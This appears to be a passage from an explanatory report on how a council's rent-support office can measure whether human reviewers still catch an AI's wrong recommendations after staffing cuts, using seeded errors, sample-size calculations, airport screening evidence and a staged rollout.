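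The figure of two minutes per case doesn't show how these changes combine. If reviewers still overrode 5 percent of recommendations, they would make about 37 overrides a day. If each override took 14 minutes as before, plus four to write a request to the supervisor, overrides would use about 675 of the team's 1,500 minutes. Every other case would get roughly 70 seconds instead of four minutes. Reviewers could save the most time by overriding less often.

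The supervisor would also have a new task. At ten minutes per request, 37 requests would fill almost her whole day. If she could spare only two hours, she would decide 12 and leave 25 waiting, unless she approved requests without reading them or reviewers stopped sending them.

HSE also tells employers to staff for abnormal days as well as normal ones. With one of the four reviewers ill, the other three would have 90 seconds per case. If the AI failed for a day and each application took 12 minutes to decide from scratch, the whole team would need six days to decide that day's 750 applications. The transition also adds work, because someone has to cover for the people learning or teaching the new rules. The two experienced reviewers should therefore stay until their colleagues have learned the new district's rules and can manage without their help.

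### What to measure, and how each measure can mislead

The office needs a baseline before anything changes. The most direct measure is the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that when a reviewer misses one, her employer could give her a break, a different task or more training. The ICO's audit toolkit *Human review* describes a related exercise, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

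The catch rate for seeded errors is informative only if the errors are realistic. Invented errors tend to be too obvious, so the office should copy mistakes its AI has made, which it can find in appeals and rechecked files. It should then divide them at random between the periods before and after the change, so that neither set is easier than the other.

Some of the seeded errors should also benefit the office, such as wrong refusals that save it money. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's help. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers who catch every overpayment might still let unfair refusals through.

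False overrides need a different method. If reviewers wrongly change 1.5 percent of correct recommendations, seeding 173 correct ones would produce only two or three false overrides, too few to compare. The office learns more by rechecking real overrides. Suppose experienced colleagues reassess 200 of them and find 56 wrong, then reassess a random sample of all cases and find the AI wrong in 6 percent. Combined with the 5 percent override rate, these figures imply that reviewers wrongly change about 1.5 percent of correct recommendations.

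As with the lender's files, whoever rechecks a case should not know what the AI or the reviewer decided. The EDPS similarly recommends having two people assess a case independently. It also warns that rechecking happens after the decision has taken effect and does not help people whose cases are not in the sample. The office should correct every mistake it finds and look for similar ones.

Time per case is easy to record, but it can include time when the file is open and the reviewer is away. Patterns in review time are more informative than the average. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the work is more complex. For example, a reviewer who spends two minutes each on a one-page application and a forty-page one is probably not reading the longer one.

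The share of override requests that the supervisor refuses can fall simply because reviewers stop sending the ones she might refuse. If she refuses 10 of 40 requests in one month, and reviewers send only their ten safest requests the next month, her refusal rate could fall from 25 percent to zero. The office therefore has to count the requests as well. It also has to recheck some of the refused ones, because a high refusal rate is not a problem if the requested overrides were wrong.

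One measure proposed by a working group at the seminar Langer and colleagues reported on is time to resolve. If the average covers only finished cases, it can stay low while the queue grows. For example, a supervisor who decides the 12 newest requests on the day they arrive has an excellent average, even if she leaves 25 others undecided every day. The number of open requests and the age of the oldest would show the backlog.

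Finally, the office finds out whether reviewers feel free to override the AI. If asked directly, they may say yes just to be polite, so it is better to ask when they last let a recommendation stand although they thought it was wrong, and why. Someone outside the office should ask, because six people cannot answer their own manager anonymously. Reviewers who never notice errors will also say they feel free to override, so their answers make sense only alongside the catch rate.

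### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the baseline catch rate is 60 percent, and the office wants to be able to detect a fall to 45 percent. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of seeded errors it needs in each period:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

In the formula, p is 0.60, q is 0.45 and m is their average, 0.525. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, counting apparent rises as well as falls. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is 173. If 2 percent of cases are seeded, the office can place ten a day in its present queue.

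| Fall in the catch rate | Seeded errors needed in each period | Working days at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 45% | 173 | 18 |
| 60% to 50% | 388 | 39 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,534 | 154 |

An office of this size therefore cannot detect small losses. It could seed errors in more cases, but reviewers would then see errors more often than usual and might become more alert. For the same reason, it should seed errors in the same share of cases in every period.

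The formula treats the reviewers as interchangeable, but their skill differs. Suppose the two who leave catch 80 percent of errors and the four who stay catch 50 percent, for a team average of 60. After the two leave, the catch rate falls to 50 percent even if nobody works any faster. Applicants suffer whether the cause is lost skill or faster work, but more time per case would not bring back the lost skill. To separate the two causes, the office has to compare the four remaining reviewers with their own earlier results. It would need about 260 seeded errors at baseline for those four to receive 173 of them.

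### What airports have learned from fake threats

Many airports already test screeners with software that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software placed a fake threat in 2.9 percent of bags.

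The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of nearly 1,200 such tests, a lower share than they found of the projected threats. But screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had roughly 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. For the rent-support office, this suggests that a catch rate from seeded errors is better for comparing two periods than for estimating how many real errors reviewers catch. If its reviewers catch 60 percent of the seeded errors, they may well catch a smaller share of the AI's own errors.

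The average score on the fakes rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. The rent-support office can avoid this doubt by never showing a reviewer the same seeded error twice. It should also spread the errors evenly over the working day. CASRA (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, mentions a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes, and their performance then fell at an increasing rate.

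Scoring individual reviewers takes far more data than scoring the team. At the airport, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues consider that enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. With 173 seeded errors, each of the six reviewers would see about 29. If the airport's figures applied here, the reliability would be about 0.4, and most of the variation between reviewers' scores would be due to chance.

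### Seeding a live queue safely and fairly

A seeded error can do harm if a reviewer misses it and the decision takes effect. The safest method is to invent the applicant and have the software block any letter or payment. If the office instead plants a wrong recommendation on a real application, it has to return the case to the queue with the original recommendation. Similarly, a screener at the airport who found a fake threat had to inspect the bag again without it. With either method, the office should first try a few seeded errors outside working hours to confirm that the block works.

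Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, as the airport screeners did, but not which cases they are. A reviewer who discovered secret tests would have good reason to distrust every later measurement, even if secrecy might give more accurate results for a few weeks. Reviewers also have to treat every suspicious case as real. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake threat.

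Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could later use the data to evaluate staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people have a reason to aim for it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. If the rent-support office did the same, reviewers might learn to recognise seeded errors instead of real ones, or override anything that looked odd. The office would also be punishing reviewers largely for bad luck, because each would see so few cases. It should therefore report only the team's results and promise in writing not to use individual results for discipline.

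Airports tell screeners immediately whether they have spotted a fake item, which helps them learn. In a before-and-after comparison, that learning could hide the damage from a heavier workload. The rent-support office's test applicants are fictitious, so it can wait until the end of each period to go through the missed errors with the team. Seeding also takes time away from real applicants, but ten test cases a day use only 45 of the team's 2,250 minutes.

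### Setting the limit, then changing one thing at a time

Before it changes anything, the council has to decide how much worse the review may get. If it lets the catch rate fall by 15 percentage points, and the AI is wrong in 6 percent of cases, the change could add nine wrong decisions per 1,000. At 750 cases a day and 250 working days a year, almost 1,700 more applicants a year would get the wrong result. The council might well prefer a stricter limit for that reason, but the office would then need more seeded errors to test whether the review stays within it.

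Statistics cannot determine how many wrong decisions are acceptable. A working group at a seminar reported by Langer and colleagues held that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement. The manager who has to deliver the savings should not make that judgement alone. HSE wants a senior manager to champion safety during a reorganisation and independent experts to challenge the plan.

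The office also needs a rule for interpreting its results. Suppose reviewers caught 104 of 173 seeded errors before the change and 92 of 173 after it. A manager could truthfully report that this 7-point fall is not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3-point improvement to a 17-point fall, which is beyond the limit. The office therefore adopts the kind of test that the Swedish screening trial used and goes ahead only if the whole interval stays within the limit. It undoes the change if the best estimate is a fall of 15 points or more. Otherwise, it collects more data or alters the plan.

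HSE advises against making too many changes at once, so the office starts with the supervisor's approval and leaves staffing unchanged. The figures below are invented but consistent with one another.

| | Present review | Supervisor approves overrides | Five reviewers, 600 cases | Four reviewers, 750 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Seeded errors that reviewers tried to correct | 104 of 173 | 101 of 173 | 97 of 173 | 73 of 173 |
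| Seeded errors corrected in the end | 104 | 85 | 97 | 73 |
| Fall in catch rate, in points (95% interval) | – | 11 (1 to 21) | 4 (−6 to 14) | 18 (8 to 28) |
| Estimated wrong decisions per 1,000 | 38 | 42 | 40 | 49 |

Under the approval rule, reviewers tried to correct nearly as many errors as before, but the supervisor refused 16 of their 101 corrections. If a recheck of real requests showed that she refused right and wrong overrides at the same rate, the rule was not filtering out careless overrides. The office would then drop the rule and ask her to recheck a sample of finished cases instead, including some that reviewers left unchanged.

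The next stage, with five reviewers and part of the new district's applications, passes narrowly. With four reviewers and all the applications, the estimated fall is 18 points, so the office goes back to five reviewers and 600 cases. It can do so only because it kept the fifth reviewer's post open and the neighbouring district kept enough staff to take back 150 applications a day. HSE tells employers to be ready to reverse a decision "however uncomfortable this might be", and a staffing cut is much harder to reverse after the staff have left.

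The stages take about three months in all, and other things can change in that time. Seeded errors test the reviewers but not the AI, so if the supplier released a worse version halfway through, the catch rate might stay the same while wrong decisions rose. The office should recheck the AI's error rate at each stage, because the estimates in the table assume that it stays at 6 percent. Reviewers may also get better with practice or slower in a busy season. Alternating the old and new workloads week by week would reduce these problems, though reviewers who get used to hurrying may keep hurrying in the quiet weeks.

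HSE recommends planning later reviews because effects can take six months to a year to appear. In the rent-support office, the five reviewers may cope at first because they still remember what their former colleagues taught them. Seeding errors again after six months and after a year would test whether they still cope.

### Whether agencies should have to prove that review works

The council in this example chose to test its review. Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm an algorithm does. He would require any government agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify it first and to show with empirical evidence that people can do the oversight it plans. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic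 approval. Green would also require monitoring afterwards.

His proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to rely on the review. This matters for the rent-support plan because the council's managers had assumed without evidence that a supervisor's approval would improve decisions. Green has also described a more ordinary problem, which is workload. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his comments on human oversight of Gmail's spam protection, where he said that the overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

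An obvious objection is the cost. If each seeded error takes half an hour to prepare, the 692 used in the four periods take about 55 working days to prepare and another six or seven to review, which is roughly a quarter of one person's year. At the old pace, 750 cases a day would need nine reviewers, and the council planned to employ four, so the test costs little compared with the salaries the council hoped to save. An office with 50 cases a day could plant only one error a day at the same seeding rate and would need about eight months for each period. Small offices that use the same AI could share a set of seeded errors and pool their results, but only if they measured the same things. The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well oversight works, partly so that regulators can assess it systematically.

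Requiring proof in advance could also delay a useful system, and nobody asks for the same proof about staff who decide without AI. A fair test would include their error rate as well. Requiring public approval for every small staffing change would be excessive, but outside approval of large changes has a precedent. According to HSE's 2003 guidance, British nuclear operators had to submit their most significant organisational changes to the regulator for agreement before making them, with documents showing that the risks would be kept under control.

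If a review fails its test, the organisation could restore the time, skill or authority that reviewers lack. If it cannot or will not, there is a case for dropping the review. With the rent-support office's AI and a false override rate of 1.5 percent, reviewers make decisions worse overall if they catch less than about 24 percent of the AI's errors. Such a review costs money, introduces mistakes and reassures people who would otherwise ask harder questions about the AI.

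But dropping the human review does not make the AI acceptable. Sixty of every 1,000 applicants would still get a wrong decision, and in many places the law would treat the decisions as solely automated. The council would have to defend that error rate openly. It could spend the money it saved on a better appeals process, though this would help only those who appealed. It could also stop using the AI and go back to deciding applications by hand. The EDPS goes further and wants systems that break the law or violate fundamental rights to be prohibited outright, however good the human review.
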